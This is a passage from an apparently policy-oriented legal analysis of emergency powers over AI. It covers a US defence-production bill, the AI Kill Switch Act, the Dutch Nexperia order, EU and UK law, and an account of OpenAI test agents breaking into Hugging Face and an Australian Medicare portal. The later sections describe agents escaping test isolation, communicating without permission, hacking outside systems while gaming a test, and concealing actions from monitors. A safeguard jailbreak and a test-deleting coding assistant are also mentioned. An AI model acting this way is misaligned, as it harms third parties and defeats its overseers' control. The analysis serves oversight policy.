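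The narrower reading is better. Another sentence in section 101 requires agencies to write rules for using these powers in both emergency and non-emergency conditions, and the bill amends that sentence but keeps those words. It also seems unlikely that a unanimous committee meant to stop routine military purchasing whenever no emergency applied. The broader reading has some support because the new condition refers to "the powers" without repeating the limit to civilian distribution. Legislators who rely on the Service's summary might vote for the bill believing it restrains the President more than it does.

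| Order | Current law | H.R. 7688, narrow reading | H.R. 7688, broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon puts its order for Claude ahead of other customers' | President deems it necessary or appropriate | President deems it necessary | An emergency is also required |
| Officials reassign the chips in one data centre | President deems it necessary or appropriate | President deems it necessary | An emergency is also required |
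| Officials ration AI chips across the country | Findings of scarcity and hardship | The same findings and an emergency, for up to 545 days | The same findings and an emergency, for up to 545 days |

On the narrow reading, Hegseth could have made the same threat in February with almost the same legal force. On the broad reading, he would have had to connect Claude to a declared emergency. That would not have been difficult, because an emergency over Iran was already in force and American forces began striking the country the day after his deadline. He would have had more trouble justifying the terms, since he wanted Claude for all lawful uses, not just for operations against Iran.

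Under the bill, a President would need an emergency to ration chips nationwide, and his control would expire, but he could probably take chips from a single developer without an emergency or a time limit. The DPA already protects the market more than it protects any one company, and the bill would widen that gap.

### What a declaration would add

The President declares emergencies himself, dozens are already in force, and H.R. 7688 would not require a new one. Unlike IEEPA, the bill would not require a threat from abroad, so an accident at an American developer would qualify if the President declared an emergency over it.

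Unlike under IEEPA, however, an emergency declaration under H.R. 7688 would not give the President any powers by itself. It would be an added requirement for using a power that still depended on scarcity. If chips were plentiful, the President could declare an emergency over a model that was breaking into power companies and still have no authority to ration the chips it ran on.

The bill's most useful restraint may be its requirement that the powers be "used to address" the emergency. Section 101(b) leaves the existing findings to the President by referring to what he "finds", but the House text states the new condition as a fact. A court could therefore accept his declaration without question and still review whether rationing chips addressed the declared emergency, much as the Court of International Trade did with the drug-trafficking tariffs.

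This would rule out some uses, such as rationing chips under an emergency over the Mexican border. But other declarations are broad enough to help a President who wanted to slow AI. Under the 2015 emergency over foreign hacking, he could reserve chips for people looking for flaws in public computer systems. Under the August 2026 emergency over grid equipment, he could ration American-made transformers if a ban on foreign ones had made them scarce. Sending them to hospitals and households first would address the emergency and delay the data centre in Texas.

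Other parts of the bill would enlarge the government's powers. Agencies could waive their own rules to speed up purchases of "critical technologies", a term taken from foreign investment law that probably covers advanced AI chips. A waiver could shorten the time a cloud company gets to answer a priority order. The bill would also add public health preparedness to the definition of national defence. The Pentagon or the health department could then more easily justify a priority order for computing power to design vaccines, even before an outbreak.

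The bill would require any civil suit challenging an action under the DPA to be brought in the federal appeals court in Washington. If Hegseth had used the DPA against Anthropic under this rule, the company would have had to bring any challenge in the court that later upheld a supply chain designation against it.

The reporting power that President Biden used in 2023 would become slightly narrower. Officials could demand information "necessary" to administer the DPA, but no longer whatever the President thought "appropriate, in his discretion". A permanent system of quarterly reports would be harder to defend under that wording than a single survey. Officials would not need an emergency to ask for either. The maximum fine for refusing would rise from $10,000 to $100,000.

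### The DPA's expiry date

Most of the DPA is temporary. Those parts lapsed in October 2025, and Congress revived them that November in the law that ended a government shutdown. Legilist's *Continuing Appropriations, Agriculture, Legislative Branch, Military Construction and Veterans Affairs* gives 30 January 2026 as the end of that law's funding for most agencies, and the revived parts of the DPA were due to expire the same day. Congress later extended them to 30 September.

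Congress then extended the DPA again. The Senate Appropriations Committee's August draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), replaced "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026" in the expiry clause. National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) says Trump signed the resulting law, H.R. 6500, on 2 September. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) dates the signing to 3 September and lists defence production among the authorities the law extended.

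In early December 2026, the DPA was days from expiring, and H.R. 7688, which would extend it to 30 September 2031, had not passed. Congress was expected to approve another stopgap spending law, and the White House had suggested one lasting until 31 March, as Trapnell reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026). Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) describes the main obstacle as a dispute over whether the spending law should halt military operations against Iran.

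A sunset should make Congress periodically reconsider a power. The Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 renewals since 1950, or about one every 17 months, but a renewal that changes one date in a long spending law gives little reason to discuss what should trigger the power. Lapses are no more deliberate than renewals. If Congress missed the December deadline because of Iran, officials would lose the power to place priority orders, even during an AI accident.

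The expiry clause exempts the sections on voluntary agreements, so AI developers could still use them to negotiate a joint pause after such an accident, though the government could not compel anyone to join.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the second bill on 23 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Kill Switch Act including Artificial Intelligence authority governance* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9917. They introduced it days after the disclosure that a frontier model had hacked another AI company, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The sponsors' draft is dated 13 July, before the attack became public, so they probably did not write its definitions with the attack in mind.

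The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) describes a power to slow or shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". That phrase does not appear in the draft, and it gives the wrong idea of the trigger. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security must determine that a "covered incident" has already occurred, outside red-teaming or other structured testing. There are four kinds:

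1. Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
3. The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include removing its own safety restrictions without permission and gaining unauthorised access to its weights.

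The second kind of incident has a high threshold, which officials could usually check against death certificates or financial losses. The fourth requires no harm at all. A coding assistant told to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests instead, which arguably counts as pursuing an unintended goal. Few people would want the Homeland Security Secretary to shut down a widely used model over that, but the definition seems to allow it. The only protection would be another clause, which requires the order to be proportionate to the incident.

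The exemption for testing causes a different problem. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a model that escaped from that environment would probably lose the exemption. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a developer could argue that its model was still being tested when it did damage outside that environment.

### Which developers it covers

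The bill applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing, valued at the market price of cloud services. At the assumed rent of $4.8 million a day, the training run in Texas would pass that threshold on day 21, after about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold is, at that price, somewhat higher than the 10²⁶ operations in Biden's reporting order. If chips became cheaper, a developer could do more training before reaching it.

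The developer must also operate such a system, make it available to others, and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue condition would exempt every new model, because a model released in June has no revenue from the year before. A judge would more likely count revenue from any of the developer's systems that are large enough.

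Even on that reading, a well-funded laboratory with no product on sale would be exempt. The Secretary could do nothing about the Texas developer's half-trained model on day 60 if the developer were such a laboratory, but she could probably act if it already sold an older frontier model. The bill lists stopping a model from answering requests, cutting off users and shutting the system down as possible orders, and does not mention training. But the list is not exhaustive, and shutting down a system that is attacking power companies would make little sense if its training could continue.

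The Secretary could close some of these gaps herself. She would have to revise the definitions of covered systems and companies within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that. Congress would define what counts as an incident but would let her decide who could be ordered to respond to one. She could update the definitions as the technology changes, and she could also change them to cover a particular company she wanted to reach.

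### Evidence, appeals and duration

The Secretary would act through the director of the government's cybersecurity agency and consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The draft sets no standard of proof and requires no technical test or published finding. The Secretary would have to report her determination to Congress, but the draft sets no deadline for the report. Information companies gave her would be exempt from public records laws.

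A company would have 15 days after becoming aware of an incident to report it to the government. If the Texas model began breaking into outside computers on day 60, the company could lawfully wait until day 75 to report it. The victims might report the break-ins sooner, but they might not know which model had attacked them.

After receiving an order, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The request would not suspend the order, and if the Secretary did not answer within five days, it would count as refused. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue, but the bill sets no deadline for the court. In Anthropic's challenge to its supply chain designation, the same court took 30 days to refuse a suspension and 200 days to decide the case.

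A shutdown order would have no end date. Once the company had repaired the fault, it could argue that the shutdown was no longer proportionate, but it would have to persuade the Secretary or a court. Even the rationing power in H.R. 7688 ends after 545 days. A shutdown order should have a much shorter limit, because officials would issue it quickly and on incomplete evidence.

A company that disobeyed an order would risk a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. That is about four times the daily rent of the Texas chips. The penalty might still not deter the largest developers, because a company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from its system takes in more than $20 million a day. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the law.

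The bill excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A developer whose shutdown mechanism failed during an attack could therefore take almost a month to repair it without a penalty. No shutdown mechanism could turn off copies of a model whose weights the developer had published, although the Secretary must consider how companies release weights when revising the definitions.

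### How the two bills would work in practice

Lieu argues that the government needs "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models", in a statement quoted in his office's *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action, bipartisan House bill*. His bill would supply the authority for most large commercial developers. On day 60 the Secretary would not need a foreign connection, a chip shortage or a defence project waiting to use the chips. Under H.R. 7688 officials could still only buy or reassign the chips for a defence purpose, whether or not there was an emergency.

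The Kill Switch Act would be far less useful for a danger that officials had only predicted. When Amazon researchers reported a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, nobody had shown that the model had caused an incident outside testing. Under the bill, the Secretary could not have ordered Fable shut down based on that report. The bill mentions evidence of a "credible risk" only as something for her to consider when she writes rules on the shutdown tools that companies must maintain.

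Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes another proposal, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, that would require testing and oversight of the most advanced systems. Hawley says it would better inform Congress and the public. Compulsory testing could give officials evidence before an accident, but under the Kill Switch Act the Secretary could not issue an order because of a bad test result until the model did something similar outside the test.

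Requiring an actual incident usefully prevents officials from shutting down a model because of speculation or a political dispute. A developer's refusal to accept the Pentagon's contract terms would not be a covered incident, but under H.R. 7688 it could still lead to a priority order, and on the narrow reading the Pentagon would not need an emergency.

The broad definition of loss of control undermines much of that protection. Developers are usually the first to notice when their models conceal something or pursue the wrong goal. The bill would make them report it, and the report could give the Secretary grounds for a shutdown. A developer that investigated its models thoroughly would expose itself to more orders than a careless rival. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring serious harm, or an immediate threat of it, before a loss of control justified a complete shutdown. Smaller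 failures could still justify lesser orders, such as disabling one capability.

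## European emergency powers: the Nexperia order, EU and UK law

The Dutch government has used an emergency law against a chip company in peacetime. On 30 September 2025 Vincent Karremans, the Minister of Economic Affairs, invoked the Goods Availability Act of 1952 against Nexperia, a manufacturer based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Bloomberg Law's *Dutch Seize Chinese-Owned Chipmaker in First Use of 1952 Law* (2025) reports that this was the Act's first use.

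Nexperia makes simple chips for cars, consumer electronics and telecoms equipment, not AI processors. *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' letter to parliament of 19 November 2025, calls them "legacy" chips and contrasts them with the far more powerful chips in AI systems and smartphones. Car factories have to stop production without Nexperia's chips, even though nobody could train a frontier model on them.

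### An emergency that need only be conceivable

The *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952), published in the Staatsblad, let any Dutch minister issue an order he considered necessary to keep goods available in a war, a threat of war or related extraordinary circumstances. The trigger is now looser, because a minister may act to keep goods available "in preparation for emergencies", even before one has begun.

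Three members of parliament asked Karremans which emergency he had in mind. He answered that a serious threat to Dutch economic security could count as one (questions and answers in Verouden, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*). He added that the Act requires only that an emergency be conceivable, not that a specific one be expected. He argued that if production left Europe, a later disruption abroad could do the kind of damage seen during COVID-19.

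On that reading, the word "emergency" hardly limits a minister, because a shortage of almost any important product is conceivable. The stronger limit is the purpose of the order, which must be to keep goods available.

### Twelve days from the first report to the order

According to the official timeline (Karremans (2025), *Beantwoording verzoek over tijdslijn*), the ministry received its first reports on 18 September. Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was allegedly moving money, technology and intellectual property to a foreign company he controlled outside the Nexperia group. There were also advanced plans to close or shrink the European sites once enough had been transferred. Karremans decided in principle on 25 September, consulted the prime minister and several other ministers, and issued the order on 30 September.

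The order could last up to a year. The law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention* describes it as a ban on any changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, operations or staff. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) describes a milder measure under which the minister could block or reverse decisions that might harm the company, its future in Europe or the supply of its chips, while normal production continued. Karremans rejected reports that he had taken control of Nexperia and said he was only supervising it. He did not run the factories, but Nexperia lost a good deal of control because it needed his consent to move its own property.

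Karremans also kept the order secret. Third parties made it public on 12 October, and he explained it to parliament two days later in a letter from the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs. He said that telling more people beforehand would have made the feared transfers more likely. That is a good reason for keeping the order secret until it took effect on 30 September, but a weaker one for keeping it secret afterwards. He has still not published the legal advice he received, which he says contains confidential business information.

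Some people suspected American pressure because the United States had extended its sanctions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies the day before. Karremans denied acting on any other country's instructions.

### How an order to protect supply led to a shortage

Nexperia makes most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain, then ships them to China, Malaysia and the Philippines, where workers cut, package and test the chips. On 4 October, four days after the order, China began to require licences for deliveries from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Licences were slow and uncertain, and some customers ran out of chips. Honda had to halt production of some cars, and Mercedes-Benz was among the companies looking for other suppliers, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*.

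Karremans had written the order so that it would not affect normal production or exports, and he told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that he had considered various scenarios beforehand, but neither precaution could constrain the Chinese government. He argues that without the order, Europe would soon have lost Nexperia's wafer production and depended entirely on other countries. He may be right, but judging the order means weighing that predicted loss against a shortage that actually happened.

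China began granting licences again after President Trump and President Xi met in late October. Karremans suspended the order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) described China's steps to restore supply as "a show of goodwill". Karremans told parliament that Nexperia no longer showed signs of the conduct that had worried him, and that suspending the order would help the talks with China. Nexperia still has to tell him if it moves equipment or knowledge between its sites.

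### The court that outlasted the minister

The day after the order, several Nexperia directors went to the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles disputes within companies. It suspended Zhang, appointed a director with a deciding vote and put all but one of the shares under an administrator. The court acted under ordinary company law, so its measures stayed in force when Karremans suspended his order. He cited them as one reason he could safely do so.

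On 11 February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation. It found signs that Zhang had changed Nexperia's strategy without internal consultation and that the company had stopped honouring agreements with the ministry, which gives Karremans's concerns some independent support. On 11 November the court ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business. Wingtech says the fines for disobeying could reach €300 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

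Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China. Wingtech now controls Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries, so Nexperia has in practice split in two. Nexperia has sued Wingtech, which says the claim is for $2 billion, according to The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*.

Wingtech is also preparing an arbitration claim against the Dutch state for more than $8 billion. A lawyer quoted in Techzine's *Wingtech eist miljarden van Nederland na ingreep bij Nexperia* doubts that Wingtech will win the full amount, partly because the state can blame the losses on the court.

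### Could the Dutch Act stop a model?

The 1952 text defines goods to include intangible things, which could cover model weights. It lets a minister forbid moving a good or require its owner to use it differently. If the foreign owner of a Dutch AI developer tried to move the developer's best model abroad, a minister could use much the same reasoning as in the Nexperia case to order the developer to keep a copy in the Netherlands.

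The law is harder to use for switching off a dangerous model, because it is meant to keep goods available and a shutdown makes something unavailable. The minister would have to argue that the shutdown protected other goods. If the model were attacking power stations, he could argue that stopping it kept their equipment working. A court might accept that during an attack, but it would be a strained use of the law. The 1952 text also requires the state to compensate owners for losses caused by an order, so shutting down a large data centre could be expensive.

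### EU powers over shortages and over models

The European Union has two emergency laws for shortages and a standing power over AI models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes the emergency measures. The Council, which represents the national governments, activates them.

| | Chips Act, crisis stage | Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, emergency mode | AI Act, Article 93 |
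|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A chip shortage that seriously harms critical sectors | A crisis that severely disrupts free movement or vital supply chains | The Commission considers a measure "necessary and appropriate" |
| Who decides | The Council | The Council | The Commission |
| Duration | Up to 12 months | Up to six months at a time | No emergency period |
| Main instrument | Priority orders to chip factories | Priority requests, which companies may decline | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model |

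Under the EU Chips Act of 2023, the Commission may require certain chip factories to fill an order before their other work. It may do so only if a chip shortage prevents the supply, repair or maintenance of essential products in critical sectors, such as energy, health, transport and defence, to an extent that would harm society, the economy or security. This power covers factories with a special status under the Act and companies that accepted the obligation in return for public money.

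The Council did not activate the crisis stage over Nexperia, and priority orders probably would not have helped. Germany had excluded Nexperia from a subsidy programme, so the company was less likely to have accepted an obligation to fill such orders. The missing chips were also in China, where an EU order has no force.

The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act has applied since 29 May 2026. The EU adopted it after countries closed borders and hoarded supplies during COVID-19. Its vigilance mode is for threats that could become an emergency within six months, and officials then monitor the supply of critical goods and services. In emergency mode, the Commission can also ask companies to prioritise particular orders. A company that accepts must deliver, and the order takes precedence over its other contracts.

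The Act leaves the supply of semiconductors to the Chips Act, but it covers services, and the Council could in principle list cloud computing as a service needed in a crisis. If an AI model disrupted ports and payment systems across Europe, that might well meet the trigger for emergency mode, and the Commission could then ask a cloud company to give its chips to the people repairing the damage. The company could decline, and the Commission could not order it to shut the model down.

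Under the Chips Act, the Commission could direct a factory's future output to hospitals or power companies, but it could not take chips already running in a data centre. It could not use the Act's emergency powers at all without a chip shortage, however dangerous an AI model was.

### Article 93 of the AI Act

The Commission can act under Article 93 of the AI Act without an emergency. It may ask the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A recall goes furthest because it reaches customers who already have the model. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026, although providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

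The Commission usually starts by gathering information. It can demand documents from the provider, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a risk. The Commission can then test the model through a programming interface or examine its source code. Before asking for a measure, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and if the provider offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise binding.

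Article 93 uses the word "request", but a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum fine would be €900 million.

The Commission may ask a provider to reduce a risk if testing has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, which broadly means serious harm that could spread widely across the EU. The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall does not repeat this condition, so on its wording the Commission could seek the harshest measure on the general ground that it was necessary and appropriate. A court would probably still demand strong evidence, because EU institutions must act proportionately.

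If the Commission had wanted to restrict Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and its enforcement powers had already applied, it could have dealt with the jailbreak directly, without having to describe a safety flaw as an export or ask about customers' nationality. It would normally have had to give Anthropic at least ten working days to respond, though it can shorten or skip that step in urgent cases. Anthropic could then have challenged the decision in the EU's courts.

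The Commission could not use Article 93 of the AI Act to stop a training run on day 60, even if the data centre were in France. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. The Commission could stop the developer from selling the finished model in Europe, but not from completing it or using it elsewhere.

### Britain's Civil Contingencies Act

British ministers could stop the run using Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows the King to make emergency regulations on their advice. A senior minister may make the regulations instead if waiting for the King would cause serious delay. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, including banning an activity and requisitioning or destroying property.

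The Act defines an emergency in three ways:

- an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare in the United Kingdom or part of it
- an event or situation that threatens serious damage to the environment there
- war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security

"Damage to human welfare" covers a fixed list of harms, including death, injury, damage to property, and disruption to health services, transport, communications or supplies of money, food, water and energy. Parliament did not limit the causes, so these harms could qualify whether an AI model or a flood caused them.

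The emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen. The regulations must be necessary to prevent, control or reduce its effects, and the need must be urgent. Ministers must also consider whether existing laws would be enough. They may use the emergency power if those laws might not be effective enough or if relying on them would risk serious delay.

Suppose the Texas data centre were outside London. On day 60 the half-trained model is breaking into hospital computers, and the developer refuses to stop the training run. A minister drafts regulations requiring the operator to shut down the data centre and authorising police to enter if it does not.

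The minister has a strong case. Disruption to health services is on the list, the attack is under way, and shutting down the data centre is an obvious way to limit it. She would have to describe the emergency in the regulations and declare that she was satisfied they were necessary, urgent and proportionate. The operator might reply that she could stop the attack by cutting the data centre's outside connections while training continued. If that would work, a total shutdown would be hard to justify. If officials could not tell whether the model had other ways to get out, a judge would probably let them choose the shutdown as the safer option.

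The case is much weaker if the model has only entered a few companies' office networks, because the damage must be serious. It is weaker still before training begins, because a minister who fears what a model may be able to do in six months cannot easily say that an emergency is about to occur. Her case might be stronger just before a release, if tests showed that the model could help people make a biological weapon and the developer planned to publish the weights the next morning.

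Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. The regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them, and Parliament can amend them or end them early. Approved regulations still expire after 30 days. If the minister signed the regulations on day 60, they would expire at the end of day 89, with 56 days of training left. She could make new ones, but she would have to meet every condition again and win another vote.

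Parliament therefore has to vote, as it would under a "state of siege", but ministers can act before the vote. A developer could also ask a court to strike the regulations down before they lapse. The penalties are weak because the regulations cannot create an offence punishable by more than three months in prison, so sending police to switch off the power would matter more than the threat of prosecution.

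The government did not use Part 2 even during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it relied on public health law and a new Act, so officials would be using it for the first time during an attack. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill offered a more specific route. As introduced in November 2025, it would bring large data centres under cyber security regulation and let ministers give regulated companies binding directions when a cyber threat endangered national security. But the bill was written mainly to protect those companies from attack, so it applies awkwardly when the attacker is a data centre's own customer. It also did not create a separate power to halt AI training.

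## How an AI emergency differs from a war: the Hugging Face attack as a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Of all known events, this is the most similar to the runaway model in Texas. Both companies published detailed timelines, so we can work out what each trigger would have allowed and when.

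### The attack and the response

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, but meant to keep the agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own) off the internet and isolated from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main attacker was a research model that the company never planned to release. This model was similar in scale to OpenAI's public model GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part.

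Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later examined the records at OpenAI's offices. They counted roughly 1,200 agents that communicated without permission, about 700 of which joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published in August give the main dates:

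- 11 to 13 July: The agents attacked Hugging Face from Saturday to Monday and downloaded four private code repositories, among other things. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it out.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. It had told law enforcement, but it did not know which model was responsible.
- 19 July: An alert led OpenAI to unusual activity on its own network.
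- 20 July: OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, told Hugging Face and stopped the test.
- 21 July: OpenAI told the public.
- 23 July: By this date OpenAI had shut down the whole family of research models and locked away the weights, except for one copy that it found and shut down on 29 July.
- 25 July: OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives.

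It also delayed training runs for its frontier models.

OpenAI could have acted sooner. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June an alert led staff to an earlier run of the same hacking test, and they advised that it did not need to stop. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of an internal system, but testing resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have prompted an earlier response.

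### What each trigger would have allowed

| Trigger | Did the attack meet it? | Earliest day for an order | Possible order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state of war | No | None | None |
| An unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad | No, though it might have seemed to | 16 July, by mistake | Block a foreign suspect's property |
| A national defence finding | Yes, if the President made one | 16 July to help Hugging Face, 21 July against OpenAI | Priority for defensive work, or reassignment of chips |
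| An export | No, but officials could have restricted future exports | 21 July | Require a licence to share the weights with foreigners |
| A danger defined for AI | Yes, if the law covered unauthorised break-ins | 21 July | Shut down the model |

The Hugging Face attack was not a war, but it began 19 weeks into the fighting with Iran. The President could have proclaimed a threat of war and tried to use the wire power against OpenAI. He could have done the same if OpenAI's agents had attacked no one.

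Officials would have been most tempted to use the foreign-threat trigger between 16 and 20 July, when nobody had publicly identified the attacker. Hugging Face thought the attacker might have used either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable one. Several of the best downloadable models are Chinese. If officials had guessed that a Chinese group was behind the attack, they could have used the existing emergency over foreign hackers to freeze the group's American property. Within days, they would have learned that the agents belonged to a company in California.

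A national defence finding would have been easier to make, because the test is the President's own opinion. A priority order might even have helped Hugging Face. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, they were blocked by safeguards that could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so they used GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, instead. An order to supply a less restricted model would have revived the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over what a company can be made to provide. But OpenAI already ran a programme that gave vetted defenders more access, and it had voluntarily added Hugging Face by 28 July.

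A priority order for OpenAI's chips would have been too slow. A company normally has 10 working days to answer even an order with the highest rating, so one issued on 21 July could have gone unanswered until 4 August. By then, OpenAI had already stopped the main model, on 25 July.

Export powers would have worked faster but restricted the wrong thing. On 21 July the Commerce Department could have sent OpenAI a letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June, but American staff could have kept testing the research model. If the letter had also covered GPT-5.6 Sol, the public might have lost access to a version that still had the safeguards missing from the test. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. Although this is the company's own measurement, it suggests that the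 danger was mainly in the laboratory.

A trigger written for AI fits the attack best. If it covered any unauthorised break-in by a model, it would have been met on 9 July, when one of the agents broke into an application that another company's customer was running on a cloud service. But officials could not have ordered OpenAI to do anything until they knew the agents belonged to OpenAI. By then the attack was over, and a shutdown order would mainly have made OpenAI take the steps of 23 and 25 July sooner and prevented it from reversing them.

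A duty to report early signs might have achieved more. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, would give companies 15 days to report an incident. If that duty had already applied and the discovery of 27 June had counted as an incident, OpenAI's deadline would have been 12 July, the second day of the attack. If the events of late May had counted, the deadline would have been about 10 June, a month before the attack. OpenAI would have objected that both discoveries concerned activity inside its own tests, which the bill partly exempts.

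### The Medicare break-in and an 83-day delay

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to link the attack to its own agents. It took far longer to tell the Australian government about an earlier break-in. On 18 June (19 June in Canberra), an agent researching public spending on medicines broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

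Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed its past training and tests, and by 12 August its security team had recorded the break-in. On 10 September it emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, at an address kept for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

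The government therefore waited 83 days for the email. About 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the break-in, and another 29 before it told anyone in Canberra. If the developer in Texas had been equally slow after its model broke out on day 60, officials would have heard on day 143, nearly four weeks after the training run ended. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and also wanted to know why government systems had not detected the intrusion. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

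The break-in at Australia's Medicare web portal would not have justified emergency powers on the scale of Britain's Civil Contingencies Act. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called its impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But the attack came from abroad, so a foreign-threat trigger would have suited Australia better than the United States, although the same American company was responsible for both this attack and the one on Hugging Face.

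Australian ministers responded on 10 November by accepting 18 recommendations from an official review. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presents compulsory reporting as settled policy, but the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) only tells the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that companies that report on time should get some protection from penalties, which would make developers less afraid to look for problems in their own records. If the deadline ran only from the day a company became aware of an incident, it would have shortened the last 29 days of the Medicare delay but not the first 54.

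### No enemy, and most of the evidence in private hands

A government at war usually knows whom it is fighting. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face served no country and were not acting out of hostility toward the company. They were trying to cheat on a test, so there was nobody to deter with sanctions or persuade to negotiate. The government's task was easier in one respect, because one American company could switch the agents off once it noticed them. An official in that position needs to order a single company to act, and has little use for wartime powers to ration goods and take over factories.

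She also needs evidence, and in the Hugging Face attack OpenAI held most of it. Before the 1952 steel seizure, the Secretary of Defense could say how much steel went into ammunition because his department was buying it. In July 2026, Hugging Face had records of what the intruder did on its servers, but only OpenAI could see what the agents had been told to do and how they reasoned.

The outside researchers saw a good deal of this material, including more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts, and reported that they had noted anything important OpenAI removed. But OpenAI had asked them to investigate. According to METR (2026), OpenAI also set the period they examined, and the agreed scope excluded whether its safeguards had worked, how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The researchers could not question the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable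 to its own researchers too. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also notes that the period examined was narrow.

A company's first account can be wrong even if it is honest. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords or access keys. By the end of the month, it said the model had accessed some, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). Officials relying on the email alone would have underestimated how serious the incident was. A law on AI emergencies should therefore let officials demand records as soon as they suspect an incident, before they have enough evidence for a shutdown.

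### Cause, warning and ending

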